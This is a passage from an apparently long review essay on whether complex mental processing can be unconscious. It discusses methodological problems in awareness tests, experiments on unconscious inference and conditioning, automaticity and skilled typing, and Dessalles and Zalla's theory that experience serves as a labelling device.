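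Shanks found the same problem in real data. Forty people searched for a letter T among Ls, and some arrangements appeared repeatedly. They found the T about 81 milliseconds faster in repeated arrangements than in new ones. In an awareness test afterwards, they saw the repeated arrangements with the T replaced by another L, and had to say which quarter of the screen the T belonged in. Fourteen people got 25% or less right, which is no better than chance, yet their responses had sped up by 116 milliseconds. These 14 seemed to have learned the arrangements unconsciously, but in the second half of the awareness test they scored eight percentage points higher and, as a group, were no longer at chance.

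The 14 people may still have had unconscious knowledge. Truly unaware learners could produce similar results on the main task, and selecting people afterwards doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin argued in 2021 that regression to the mean does not explain away unconscious processing. Experimenters can address the problem by choosing people with one awareness test and measuring what they saw with a separate one.

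Researchers can also miss awareness without excluding anybody. Miguel Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments on learning repeated arrangements, none of which had found significant awareness by itself. The pooled data showed that people were slightly aware. The average test was so small that it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting real awareness. *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing* (Rothkirch and Hesselmann, 2017) adds that researchers who can choose freely among many measures and analyses will inevitably overestimate unconscious processing.

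Other experimenters select trials instead of people, keeping only those on which the person reported seeing nothing. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* that this does not isolate trials with unseen stimuli either. In their own data, people could still distinguish stimuli well on trials where they gave the lowest visibility rating. They recommend looking for changes that make a stimulus affect behaviour more while making it harder to see. With some kinds of masking, for example, lengthening the gap between a stimulus and its mask strengthens the stimulus's effect on a key press, even though people get worse at identifying it. This is better evidence of unconscious processing because nobody has to prove that the stimulus was completely invisible. However, most known cases involve quick responses to features such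 as colour, and they are little evidence of whether people can do arithmetic unconsciously.

### Could strict tests hide real effects?

A criterion for unawareness that is too strict may exclude unconscious processing as well as conscious processing. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the dispute to cases where people report seeing nothing but guess better than chance, which only researchers who rely on subjective measures count as unconscious perception. In 1983 Anthony Marcel reported that hidden words affected people through their meaning, but he counted people as unaware if they scored below 60%. Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle could not reproduce his results with a stricter criterion. Marcel's participants may have glimpsed the words, or the stricter criterion may have left too little information for unconscious processing to use.

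Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, looked for a way to distinguish conscious from unconscious influence. A masked stimulus affected both fast and slow responses when people reported seeing it, but only fast responses when they rated it invisible. If faint conscious glimpses had produced the effect of the "invisible" stimuli, the effect should have appeared in slow responses too. Micher and colleagues conclude that people's reports were accurate and that unconscious processing can raise scores on forced-choice tests. An experimenter who requires chance performance on these tests would then exclude some of the processing she wants to study.

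In Stein's experiment with masked faces and houses, the specialised visual areas carried clearer information than earlier ones only under the more lenient, subjective criterion. Researchers might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the brain recognises unseen faces, depending on which criterion they used. The scans do not show whether the lenient criterion counted faint experiences as unseen or the strict one excluded real unconscious recognition.

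Averaging could also hide unconscious effects. If a hidden word speeds up half the participants and slows down the other half equally, the average effect is zero. Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, tested this possibility with 26 null effects from eight studies. They first used three existing statistical tests that can detect effects in opposite directions, and none found any. They then devised two more sensitive tests. One repeatedly splits a person's trials into random halves and checks whether both halves show an effect in the same direction. The other measures the size of each person's effect, whatever its direction. These tests flagged three of the 26 effects, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

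The same two tests did find hidden effects in other areas of psychology. Of 136 average effects that were not significant, one test detected real effects in differing directions in 62%, and the other in 69%. Most of these concerned how confident people felt about their answers, where such differences are plausible. Yaron and colleagues admit that typical experiments on unconscious processing have too few people and trials for their tests to be very sensitive. But they calculate that they should have found more significant results if even one in eight of the 26 effects had been real. Opposing effects are therefore unlikely to explain many of the failures, though the experimenters may still have suppressed the stimuli too strongly for any effect to occur.

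### What seems to need awareness

To find out where unconscious processing stops, researchers need to make the task harder while hiding the stimuli in the same way. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues did this in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (2026). They asked 40 Polish speakers to give advice about 60 imaginary situations, each ending with a sentence shown one word at a time. The last word appeared for about 32 milliseconds on average, between two strings of random capital letters.

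In the simple condition, the volunteers read that they would learn whether Edward was clever or stupid. They then saw "Edward is", followed by the hidden word, and had to say whether they would advise a friend to hire him. In the medium condition, they read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, or an accountant, and the hidden word gave John's profession, so they had to compare the word with the story. In the complex condition, Mary wanted somebody with a science degree, or with experience of office work, so the volunteers also had to infer whether a person in John's profession would have that background. They answered on a slider between "definitely yes" and "definitely no", and the researchers counted any answer on the correct side of the midpoint as correct.

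| Condition | What the answer requires | Correct answers | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The meaning of the hidden word | 57.9% | 187 |
| Medium | Comparing the hidden word with the story | 54.2% | 8.4 |
| Complex | Comparing the two and drawing an inference | 52.3% | 0.44 |

A Bayes factor of 187 means that the scores are 187 times more likely if there is a real effect than if people were only guessing. A value of 0.44 slightly favours guessing.

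Remiszewski and colleagues avoided several of the problems above. Before the main task, they reduced how long the hidden words appeared for each person until she could no longer tell real words from made-up ones, and they excluded no one for seeing too much. In the awareness test at that duration, people averaged 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main task and the awareness test both gave a percentage of correct answers, so the researchers could compare them directly. Three people said afterwards that they had read some hidden words, but only one wrote any down, and neither of her two words had appeared in the experiment. But the researchers did not ask people what they saw on each trial, so some may have had occasional glimpses.

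The scores do not establish a sharp limit at inference. With 40 people, the margin of error around 52.3% gives a range of about 49% to 56%, which includes the score in the medium condition. A direct comparison of these two conditions favoured no difference. Scores were better in the simple condition than in the complex one, but the volunteers in the simple condition also had no story to read, and the hidden words were plainly good or bad, whereas professions are neutral.

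The medium condition may also be easier than it looks. Whenever the right answer was "yes", the hidden word also appeared in the story, so the brain may only have had to register the repetition, without combining John's profession with Mary's wishes.

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene tested a simpler chain of operations in 2009. They asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then compare the result with five. When the digits were masked, people did better than chance on each operation alone, but not on the two in sequence. Dehaene had expected something like this based on global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness makes information available throughout the brain.

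The failure is striking because the combined task has an easy shortcut. Adding two to a digit and then comparing the result with five gives the same answer as comparing the original digit with three, and people seem able to make a single comparison like that with a masked digit. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in passing the result of one operation to the next rather than in computing the answer. People did this imperfectly even with visible digits. They began comparing the original digit with five before they had finished adding. This would cause trouble with four, for example, because four is less than five but four plus two is more.

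#### Learning across a gap

In eye-blink conditioning, a person repeatedly hears a sound and then feels a puff of air on her eye, until she starts to blink at the sound. In "delay" conditioning the sound is still playing when the puff arrives, but in "trace" conditioning it stops first, so the brain has to retain something across a silent gap.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people two sounds, only one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. They then asked 17 questions about how the sounds and puffs were related, and classed anyone with 12 or fewer right answers as unaware. Both aware and unaware people learned to blink at the right sound when it lasted until the puff (delay conditioning), but only aware people learned when a silent gap separated the two (trace conditioning). Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, like the unaware people, learned only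 in delay conditioning. Many researchers concluded that a person has to be aware of the relation between two events to learn it across a gap.

Shanks objects that Clark and Squire chose their unaware group after the experiment. In delay conditioning, awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated, so regression to the mean alone would make "unaware" people look like good learners. In trace conditioning, the correlation was about 0.7, so regression should be much smaller. Shanks admits that his objection does not explain why the two correlations were so different. It therefore weakens the claim that people learned unconsciously in delay conditioning more than it weakens the claim that trace conditioning needs awareness.

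But a correlation with awareness doesn't show that awareness caused the learning. People who paid closer attention may have both learned more and noticed more, or people may have noticed the pattern because they felt themselves blink.

Evidence from sleeping people also counts against the claim. In 2012 Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to people as they slept and followed each tone, after a gap, with a pleasant or unpleasant smell. The sleepers learned to sniff differently in response to the tones, and still did so after waking, though they had no memory of the tones or smells. However, they may have experienced something while asleep.

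In 2009 Tristán Bekinschtein and colleagues found trace conditioning in some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, but not in volunteers under propofol. They suggested that these patients had kept some consciousness. This is a reasonable guess if trace conditioning needs consciousness, but it assumes that need, so the same patients can't be used to test for it.

### Missing consciousness or a weak signal?

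Remiszewski's volunteers gave the right answer 94% of the time when the last word was clearly visible, but at most 58% of the time when it was hidden. Visible words also send a much stronger signal through the brain, so consciousness may not explain the difference. Goldstein and Hassin make this point about the whole field. If people cannot do something with a hidden stimulus, consciousness and success are correlated, but something else may cause both. They note that for many years experimenters could hide stimuli only by showing them very briefly, and so may have mistaken effects of duration for effects of consciousness.

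Continuous flash suppression was supposed to remove this difficulty. It allows longer exposure, which *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* (2018) suggests complex unconscious processes may need. But a stimulus shown for longer can still be weak. Hesselmann and Moors cite brain scans in which the flashing patterns greatly reduced the response to the hidden picture in early visual cortex, before the brain could have worked out what the picture meant. Some researchers have proposed that the suppression weakens when people attend to another part of the screen, so that the meaning of a hidden stimulus can have an effect. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues tested this with hidden numbers in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing* (2023) and found that directing attention elsewhere made no difference.

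Remiszewski's experiment and Sackur and Dehaene's are more informative, because the stimulus was equally faint in the easy and the hard tasks. They show that some operations succeed at a stimulus strength at which others fail. But a weak signal could also produce this pattern. The volunteers' scores in Remiszewski's three conditions were roughly eight, four and two percentage points above chance. Scores would fall this way if each added step lost half of the remaining signal, and a stronger signal might survive all the steps without the person experiencing it. With only 40 people, the halving may be a coincidence, but failure on the hardest task still needn't mean that the task requires consciousness.

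A better test would keep the signal equally useful and change only what people experience. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham came close in 2006. They masked a shape in two ways, and people identified it equally well under both but reported seeing it more often under one. In 2015 Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Lau used a related method to make people more confident in what they saw without making them more accurate. People had to use the stimuli to decide what to do, such as whether to respond or hold back, and greater confidence did not generally improve their performance. This suggests that the quality of the signal mattered more than how sure people felt about it. But confidence is not the same as experience, and these people saw at least something in both conditions, so the result cannot show what effect a completely unseen stimulus of the same quality would have.

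In everyday speech the signal is strong, and only the operation is unconscious. A listener who works out that the dog ran off, and not the cat, goes through several steps that build on each other, so the brain can chain operations unconsciously, at least when the stimulus is clear. But nobody has convincingly demonstrated an unconscious chain that someone puts together because an experimenter has just asked for it. The listener has been parsing sentences since early childhood, whereas Sackur and Dehaene's volunteers had probably never been asked to add two to a digit and compare the result with five before the experiment.

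## Why can a process be complex without being conscious?

A complex process can run unconsciously because a specialised system carries it out, as when someone parses speech. Long practice can also make a complex process unconscious by changing how a person does it, as with typing.

### Specialised systems

Fodor listed nine typical features of modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Two of these are that their inner steps are inaccessible and that they are encapsulated, meaning that they cannot draw on most of what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) illustrates encapsulation with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and she cannot observe the computation that makes one look longer.

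Encapsulation helps explain how a module can do something complex so quickly. A parser that uses only the sounds it receives and its own store of grammar has much less to search through than one that draws on everything the person believes. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind, or roughly one syllable. When pictures flash by at 167 milliseconds each, people can match them to a description with 96% accuracy.

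A better explanation of why the steps are unconscious starts from how information changes form from one stage of processing to the next. Encapsulation doesn't explain it, and neither does inaccessibility, because calling a step inaccessible only means that it is unavailable to consciousness and report.

### From edges to objects

Dessalles and Zalla use vision as their example. The retina supplies something like a grid of light measurements, which contains no outlines. Suppose one row of the grid reads 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, 80. A simple edge detector subtracts each value from the next and gets 0, 0, 70, 0, 0, so there is an edge between the third and fourth points. The next stage receives the edge but not the measurements, which can't be recovered from it because a row of 20s followed by 90s gives the same result. Later stages join edges into outlines, separate objects from their background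 and match a shape to what the person knows about chairs.

A system that receives only the result "chair" has no record of the subtractions that produced it, so the person can't report them, however many there were. This explains the lack of access, but it explains the lack of experience only if people can't experience what they can't access. Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness leaves that open.

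The linguist Ray Jackendoff argued in 1987 that consciousness arises at an intermediate level of processing, so people do not experience the final, most abstract result of vision. In the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), the philosopher Jesse Prinz defends this idea with evidence from vision. Low-level vision registers small edges and bits of colour. Intermediate vision represents whole objects at a particular place and from a particular viewpoint. High-level vision discards the viewpoint, so that a rose produces the same response from any angle.

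Experience seems to match the intermediate level best. When two colours alternate fast enough, people see a single fused colour, although low-level vision still processes them separately. At the high level, many neurons respond in the same way whether an object faces left or right, but the viewer can see which way it faces. If Jackendoff and Prinz are right, complex unconscious processing happens both before and after the stage that people experience, and further processing does not make a representation more conscious.

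Speech is a harder case. In Fodor's view, a listener is conscious of what a sentence means but not of the steps that produce that meaning. Jackendoff thinks she experiences the sentence's sound structure and not its meaning, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, commenting on Prinz's essay, suggests as a compromise that the meaning can be access-conscious, since she can reason with it and report it, even if only the sounds contribute to what the experience is like.

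Others object that understanding changes experience, since a Swahili sentence seems different once you have learned what it means. Prinz replies that the change comes from the mental images, emotions and different grouping of the words that understanding brings. This dispute is about the sentence's meaning, and neither side claims that the listener experiences the grammatical analysis.

Some of the evidence counts against encapsulation. If a cough replaces the sound before "eel", people hear "wheel" in "the _eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the _eel is on the orange". The end of the sentence affects how they hear a word near its beginning, so speech perception seems to use quite general knowledge about axles and oranges. But the listener just hears "wheel", without experiencing any inference from "axle". A process can therefore be unconscious even if it draws on a wide range of information.

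### What practice changes

People can learn to spot the letter J automatically, with little attention and without intending or monitoring each step, even though nobody is born with a module for it. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, studied how this happens. Before each trial, people memorised up to four characters. They then watched 20 frames flash by, each containing up to four characters, and tried to spot any they had memorised.

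In the "consistent" condition, targets never served as distractors. For example, people might always look for digits among consonants. In the "varied" condition, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. With varied targets, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember or look at. With consistent targets, the number of characters made almost no difference, and every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people check varied targets one at a time ("controlled search"), while consistent targets come to attract attention automatically.

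People already know digits and consonants as separate categories, so to see automatic detection develop from the start, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new participants to find consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. On every trial, the participants memorised four letters, and each frame showed two letters.

| Stage of training | Time per frame | Targets detected | False alarms |
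|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 trials | 200 ms | 56% | 13% |
| After 1,500 trials | 200 ms | about 90% | about 3% |
| After 2,100 trials | 120 ms | about 82% | about 5% |

With four letters in memory and two on the screen, there are eight possible matches to check in each frame, or one every 15 milliseconds at the faster speed. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that people using controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per frame to do as well. For about the first 600 trials, participants reported that they kept repeating the memorised letters to themselves and that this took a lot of attention. After that, they said they just glanced at the letters and no longer noticed any rehearsal.

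Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the targets and distractors and told people about the swap. Detection fell well below its level at the start of training. People had first needed about 900 trials to reach 90%, but after the swap they needed about 2,100. They also went back to rehearsing the letters. A person can begin a controlled search as soon as she understands the instructions, but an automatic habit takes hundreds of trials to build and even more to undo.

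These people still saw the letters but stopped noticing the rehearsal, either because it had become unconscious or because they no longer did it. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) developed a theory of the second kind, in which people stop using the original process. A beginner follows a general procedure, as a child does when she adds 8 and 5 by counting up from 8. Each time she attends to a problem, she stores a separate memory of it and retrieves whatever she stored before. Eventually she remembers "13" sooner than she can count to it, and stops counting. For Logan, a performance is automatic when it relies on retrieving a past solution in a single step.

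The theory predicts the typical effect of practice on speed,

RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ,

where RT is the time a person takes, N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time she could ever reach, b is the amount she can gain by practice and c is how quickly she learns. If a is 0.5 seconds, b is 2 seconds and c is 0.5, she needs 2.5 seconds on the first trial, 1.5 on the fourth, 1.0 on the sixteenth and 0.7 on the hundredth. More memories make it likelier that at least one will come to mind quickly, but each additional memory helps less.

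Logan suggests that automatic performance seems unconscious partly because retrieval has no intermediate steps to observe. A child adding 8 and 5 can notice herself counting "nine, ten, eleven", but remembering the answer is too quick to observe in this way. If he is right, some practised skills are poor examples of complex unconscious processing. An adult who remembers that 8 and 5 make 13 isn't counting at all, even unconsciously. Retrieval may still be complex, since her brain has to find the right answer among everything she has stored, but it is a different process from the counting she used to be conscious of.

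The evidence supports the shift to memory better than it supports the details of Logan's theory. Timothy Rickard had people practise made-up arithmetic in 1997, and by about the 60th exposure to each problem they relied entirely on memory. However, the formula fitted calculation and retrieval separately, whereas Logan's theory requires it to fit the whole course of practice. Practice also does not always replace a procedure with a memory. *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains* reports that activity in parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, fell as children became more fluent at subtraction, and concludes that they were still calculating, but more efficiently. This evidence is not very strong, because the researchers had expected more efficient calculation to raise parietal activity.

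### Learning to type

Typing is a better example of a skill that remains complex, since a skilled typist can type a sentence she has never seen before. A beginner looks for each key, keeps the rest of the word in mind, presses the key and checks the result. With practice she stops looking for keys and starts to think in words. *Typing expertise in a large student population* describes Logan's account, in which two control loops produce expert typing. An outer loop supplies the next word, without needing information about where the keys are, and an inner loop turns the word into keystrokes.

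Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) found in *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* that skilled typists know surprisingly little about the keyboard. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to 'let your fingers do the walking'* (2013), 100 volunteers typed an average of 72 words per minute, or about six keystrokes per second, with 94% accuracy. Given 80 seconds to fill in a blank keyboard, they put only about 15 letters in the right place. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), typists judged the relative positions of two keys less accurately if they only imagined the keyboard than if they first typed the letters.

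Attending to the inner loop can make typing worse. In *The Left Hand Doesn't Know What the Right Hand Is Doing*, Logan and Crump told skilled typists to type only the letters that belong to one hand. The typists slowed down and made more mistakes, even when the word had no letters to leave out. This didn't happen when colours marked the same letters, so the problem was apparently having to think about which hand types each letter.

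The typist is still conscious of typing. She sees the words and feels the keys, but she doesn't experience choosing which finger to use.

### Brain activity and practice

Brain scans generally show less activity after practice, but not in every region. In *A critical re-evaluation of fMRI signatures of motor sequence learning*, people practised sequences of finger movements for five weeks. Activity fell in parietal areas and in premotor areas, which help prepare movements, and it fell more for the practised sequences than for others. The researchers found no reliable increase in any area that the task had activated in the first week. In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, 33 people practised at home for six weeks. Parietal and premotor activity was also lower for practised than for unpractised sequences, but practice made no detectable difference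 in the primary areas for movement and touch.

Other results at first seem different. When 43 older adults learned to vary the force of their grip in *Early motor skill acquisition in healthy older adults*, activity rose in some motor areas and fell in frontal and visual ones. But that experiment covered only early practice, whereas the finger studies lasted for weeks. Activity can also rise without a region working harder, because it started below its resting level and moved closer to it. This explained the increases in three regions after practice in *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice*.

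These results suggest that the brain needs less activity in some areas to do a practised task. They are not evidence that the task became unconscious, since people presumably knew throughout that they were moving their fingers, and the scans did not measure their experience.

### Experts still pay attention

In 1994 the psychologist John Bargh distinguished four features of automatic processes: the person is unaware of the process, does not intend it, cannot easily control it, and needs little attention for it. A process can have some of these features without the others. Skilled typing needs little attention to the keys, but the typist intends to type, and Logan notes that typists can often stop within a keystroke of noticing a mistake. A person can also experience an automatic action. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, mention an athlete who attends to her opponent and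 doesn't try to control her stroke, but is fully aware of hitting the ball.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a process automatic. Logan found lists of three, five and twelve features in the literature, and cited evidence that a process can be both obligatory and effortful. Having one of the features is therefore weak evidence that a process has the rest.

The philosophers Alex Dayer and Carolyn Dicey Jennings argue that experts combine habit and thought, and reject the views that skill is pure habit or that thought guides all of it. They emphasize cases where an expert relies on automatic control at some times and attention at others. *Hierarchical control and driving* (2015) suggests when each is useful. When there was no wind and the task was predictable, drivers kept to their lane better if a second task took their attention away from driving. In unpredictable conditions, the second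 task made their lane-keeping worse. Attention seems to interfere with a routine that is working well and to help when the routine has to change.

### Novelty, conflict and missing connections

The number of steps in a process does not determine whether a person experiences any of them. A person doing long division on paper is conscious of a few dozen simple steps. When she recognises her sister's face, her brain does far more computation, and she experiences none of it. She can also add 8 and 5 either consciously or unconsciously and get the same answer. Whether she is conscious of a process may depend on whether her brain already has a reliable way of getting from the input to the response.

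Norman and Shallice propose a mechanism for this. They suppose that the brain stores each practised action as a schema, which becomes more active when conditions suit it and takes control once its activity passes a threshold. Competing schemas inhibit each other, and this is enough to control most everyday actions. A separate attentional system can raise or lower a schema's activity, but it does not carry out the action. They think people need this system when an action is new, badly learned or dangerous, when it requires planning, and when they have to suppress a habit.

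Logan's example of an absorbed driver fits this mechanism well. The driver means to take a guest to dinner, gets caught up in conversation and arrives at the office. The road to the office triggers a strong habit, and nothing boosts the weaker plan of going to the restaurant. The driver has every skill the trip requires and lacks only a fixed connection between this stretch of road and the turn for the restaurant.

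LeDoux applies a similar idea to conversation. In his 2023 book *The Four Realms of Existence*, he says that people can talk without consciously considering exactly what they are saying. But if the topic changes unexpectedly, or they disagree, they probably have to think consciously about where to take the conversation. In his later article, he says that consciousness allows new kinds of decision-making and control.

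The example plausibly describes when people stop to think, but it doesn't neatly separate conscious from unconscious processing. During the easy part of the conversation, the speaker hears her own words and usually knows what they mean. After the unexpected turn, she may think consciously about what to say, but she still doesn't experience choosing the grammar of her reply. The difference is that she now also considers the direction of the conversation.

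In *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of LeDoux's book, Lundh (2026) objects more broadly that people have experiences the whole time they are awake, not only when something surprises them. Surprise redirects this experience rather than starting it. A dull ache that has lasted all week still hurts, even though it is neither new nor in need of a decision.

Novelty doesn't always require consciousness either. Neurons in anaesthetised patients respond, though weakly, to rare tones. An unseen number can prepare the wrong hand and slow a person down, so her brain can deal with a conflict whose source she never saw. The idea that consciousness is needed for arbitrary connections has slightly better support. *Sensorimotor supremacy* (Ansorge, Neumann and colleagues, 2008) reviews experiments in which people could press a key on the same side as an unseen shape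 or the opposite side, depending on their instructions. The shape triggered the response, but only after people had consciously set up the connection.

Novelty, conflict and missing connections are therefore a reasonable guide to when people need attention and deliberate control, but a much weaker explanation of why there is experience at all.

### The reversal problem

Psychologists commonly call a process efficient when it needs little attention. By that measure, the most efficient processes tend to be unconscious. *Training Willpower* describes many experiments in which people practised a movement while doing a mental task, and needed less and less attention for the movement. As people get better at a skill, they usually become less conscious of its details. If consciousness exists because it makes processing more efficient, they should become more conscious of them. In Scientific American's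 *The Brain's Autopilot Mechanism Steers Consciousness*, Steve Ayan reports the neuroscientist Mark Solms's view that the brain tries to keep consciousness to a minimum to save energy and time.

The effects of practice are a serious problem for a simple theory that consciousness makes cognition efficient, because practice allows a fairer comparison than most. Shiffrin and Schneider's volunteers did the same task before and after training, and they did it faster and better once they no longer noticed any rehearsal.

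But part of the pattern may be true by definition. Many psychologists have treated attention as the mechanism of consciousness, and Prinz holds that people experience a representation only when attention makes it available to working memory. If so, a process that needs no attention has to be unconscious. Logan also doubts that practice always reduces the need for attention. Experimenters usually choose a second task that disrupts the beginner's procedure. Once practice lets people rely on memory instead, that task interferes less, but a different one might interfere more.

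Which process is more efficient also depends on the resource being measured. Automatic detection uses less attention but takes hundreds of trials to learn, so controlled search needs fewer learning trials if the targets change every day. An efficiency theorist could say that consciousness reduces the number of trials needed when the task keeps changing, though Shiffrin and Schneider's results show this advantage for controlled processing, not specifically for experience.

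### Does consciousness build the routines?

The best reply to the reversal problem is that people need consciousness to learn the routines they later carry out without it. A driver who changes gear without thinking once had to think about the clutch. On this view, comparing conscious and unconscious performance at a single moment is a mistake, because the unconscious performance is only possible after conscious learning.

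Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's theory of consciousness supports this reply. They hold that an animal must be conscious to learn about new stimuli made up of several features, but can often unconsciously use what it has learned. Lundh points out that this would conflict with LeDoux's view that consciousness builds on an older ability to make mental models of the world, because if animals need consciousness to learn such models, consciousness must have come first.

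A study of typing tests this reply. On the traditional account, a learner memorises the position of each key and gradually stops needing to recall it. Snyder and colleagues taught 24 skilled typists a different layout, the Dvorak keyboard. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they could place only about 17 letters on a blank keyboard, so they had apparently never memorised the layout, even while learning it. This counts against the idea that a routine starts as a conscious list of facts. But the typists had presumably looked at the keys and felt their fingers land on them, so the result leaves open whether people have to be conscious of what they practise on.

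The reply is weaker for modules. Children typically say single words at about 12 months and use complex grammar at about 24 months, without consciously practising the rules. Fodor thought modules develop mainly according to an innate pattern. Even if infants must hear speech consciously for this to happen, some unconscious process builds the parser from what they hear. Edge detection is even harder to explain as a skill that anyone once performed deliberately.

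Even for skills, experience and attention are difficult to separate. Logan's theory requires the learner to attend to each problem but leaves open whether she must also experience it. To support the reply, researchers would have to show that, with attention held equal, people learn a routine in fewer trials when they experience the material than when they don't. Clark and Squire's eye-blink experiments come close to such a test but did not separate awareness from attention.

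## Can consciousness be a labelling device?

Dessalles and Zalla propose that experience helps animals learn by labelling what they perceive and remember, so that they can tell one situation from another. Their proposal is a labelling account, a theory in which conscious experience marks mental representations by kind, source or value so that the rest of the mind can use them. Labelling accounts give consciousness one specific function, so they are compatible with parsing and practised typing being complex, efficient and unconscious, as long as neither depends on the labels.

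### Why animals would need labels

A frog treats any small flying object as food. Dessalles and Zalla point out that it cannot learn anything about flies, since they all look the same to it. If striped flies made it ill, it would go on eating them. An animal that can tell striped flies from plain ones can learn which to avoid from feedback as simple as whether the last one was edible.

An animal also has to register how good or bad a situation is, so Dessalles and Zalla distinguish perceptual labels from evaluative ones. A perceptual label identifies the situation, and there must be many of them because situations vary so much. An evaluative label needs a wide range so that the animal can tell a slight danger from a serious one. Human experience seems to suit both purposes. People experience colour, shape, temperature and sound at the same time, in combinations that rarely repeat, and their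 pain ranges from slight to extreme.

A computer can label information by adding to it. An email program puts a header in front of an attachment to identify it as a picture, and the picture doesn't change. Dessalles and Zalla argue that this wouldn't work in a neural network, because every stage of processing turns the information into something else. A header attached to the retina's measurements of light, for example, would disappear along with them at the edge detector.

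The brain could instead have a dedicated unit for every situation, but the number it needs multiplies with each extra feature. With five features of ten values each, there are

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

possible combinations, but a brain with one detector for each value needs only 5 × 10 = 50 detectors.

Dessalles and Zalla borrow another objection to dedicated units from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. If each situation has its own unit, nothing an animal learns about one carries over to another. With shared detectors, a buzzing striped fly and a silent striped fly both activate the detector for stripes, so an animal that learns to avoid one has already learned something about the other.

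A brain with shared detectors must still bind features, which means working out which ones belong to the same object. If two objects differ in all five features, the ten active detectors fit 16 different pairs of objects. Dessalles and Zalla conclude that a perceptual label is a set of bound qualities, such as red, round and sweet, and that these are the qualities people experience. They think natural selection favoured experience because it labels situations in this way.

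The argument shows why an animal would need detectors that it can combine, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not the animal experiences anything. The step about headers is also weaker than it looks, because signals from the eye and the ear arrive at different cells, so the brain can identify a signal as visual by its route. That is why people see light when they press on a closed eye. A fixed route can't label a new combination of features, so the brain still needs binding, but some labels evidently survive processing without a header.

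### Do neurons bind features by firing together?

Dessalles and Zalla suggest that the brain binds an object's features by synchrony, with the cells for those features firing at the same time. If a person sees a red square and a blue circle, the cells for "red" and "square" would fire together, and the cells for "blue" and "circle" would fire together at slightly different moments from the first pair. A cell could join one group now and another a second later, so the brain would not need a permanent connection for every combination of features.

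The idea had good early support. In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues recorded from cells in cats' visual cortex that responded to different parts of the visual field. The cells fired in synchrony when one long bar swept across both parts. The synchrony was weaker when two short bars moved in the same direction, and absent when they moved in opposite directions. But the cats were under anaesthetic, so synchrony of this kind probably doesn't guarantee experience.

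Later experiments on monkeys went against the idea. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner used two overlapping striped patterns that can look like either one moving surface or two surfaces sliding over each other. In a visual area that responds to motion, cells synchronised less when the patterns looked like a single surface, the opposite of what the theory predicts. In 2004 Pieter Roelfsema and colleagues found that synchrony in the primary visual cortex was unrelated to whether two cells were responding to the same curve. His team had earlier found that cells fired faster when they responded to the curve a monkey was attending to, and in 2023 he argued that the brain binds features by raising firing rates, without needing synchrony.

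Synchrony may still help brain areas communicate, but it is no longer a convincing general explanation of binding. A labelling theorist can instead propose that binding works through attention and faster firing. The brain could then still produce a huge variety of labels, though perhaps for only one or a few objects at a time. Both explanations concern what neurons do and leave open whether experience contributes anything.

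### Vowels, colours and by-products

Dessalles and Zalla argue separately that experience itself does the labelling. Their argument starts from three vowels, [a], [i] and [u], roughly the sounds at the start of "ow" and in "see" and "fool". Nearly all languages use them. Acousticians compare vowels by their formants, the frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat makes strongest, and these three lie at the corners of the range that people can produce. Listeners also tell them apart especially well, which an engineer designing a code would want.

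The three vowels also sound very different to us. Dessalles and Zalla think this would be a strange coincidence if experience were an evolutionary by-product. They find the same fit in colours and tastes, as blue looks closer to violet than to yellow, and pineapple tastes more like lemon than like tomato. They ask why, if experience has no part in telling things apart, there are no colours that look identical to us but that we can still distinguish. They answer that people distinguish colours by how they look, so selection favoured animals with more varied experiences.

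But experience could fit discrimination this well without having any effect on it. Posts that are far apart cast shadows that are far apart, though the shadows do nothing to separate the posts. Vowels that differ greatly acoustically also produce different patterns of brain activity. If experience depends on those patterns, it will have the right structure whether or not it has any effect. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, cite recent evidence that similarities between patterns of neural activity can explain which experiences people find similar.

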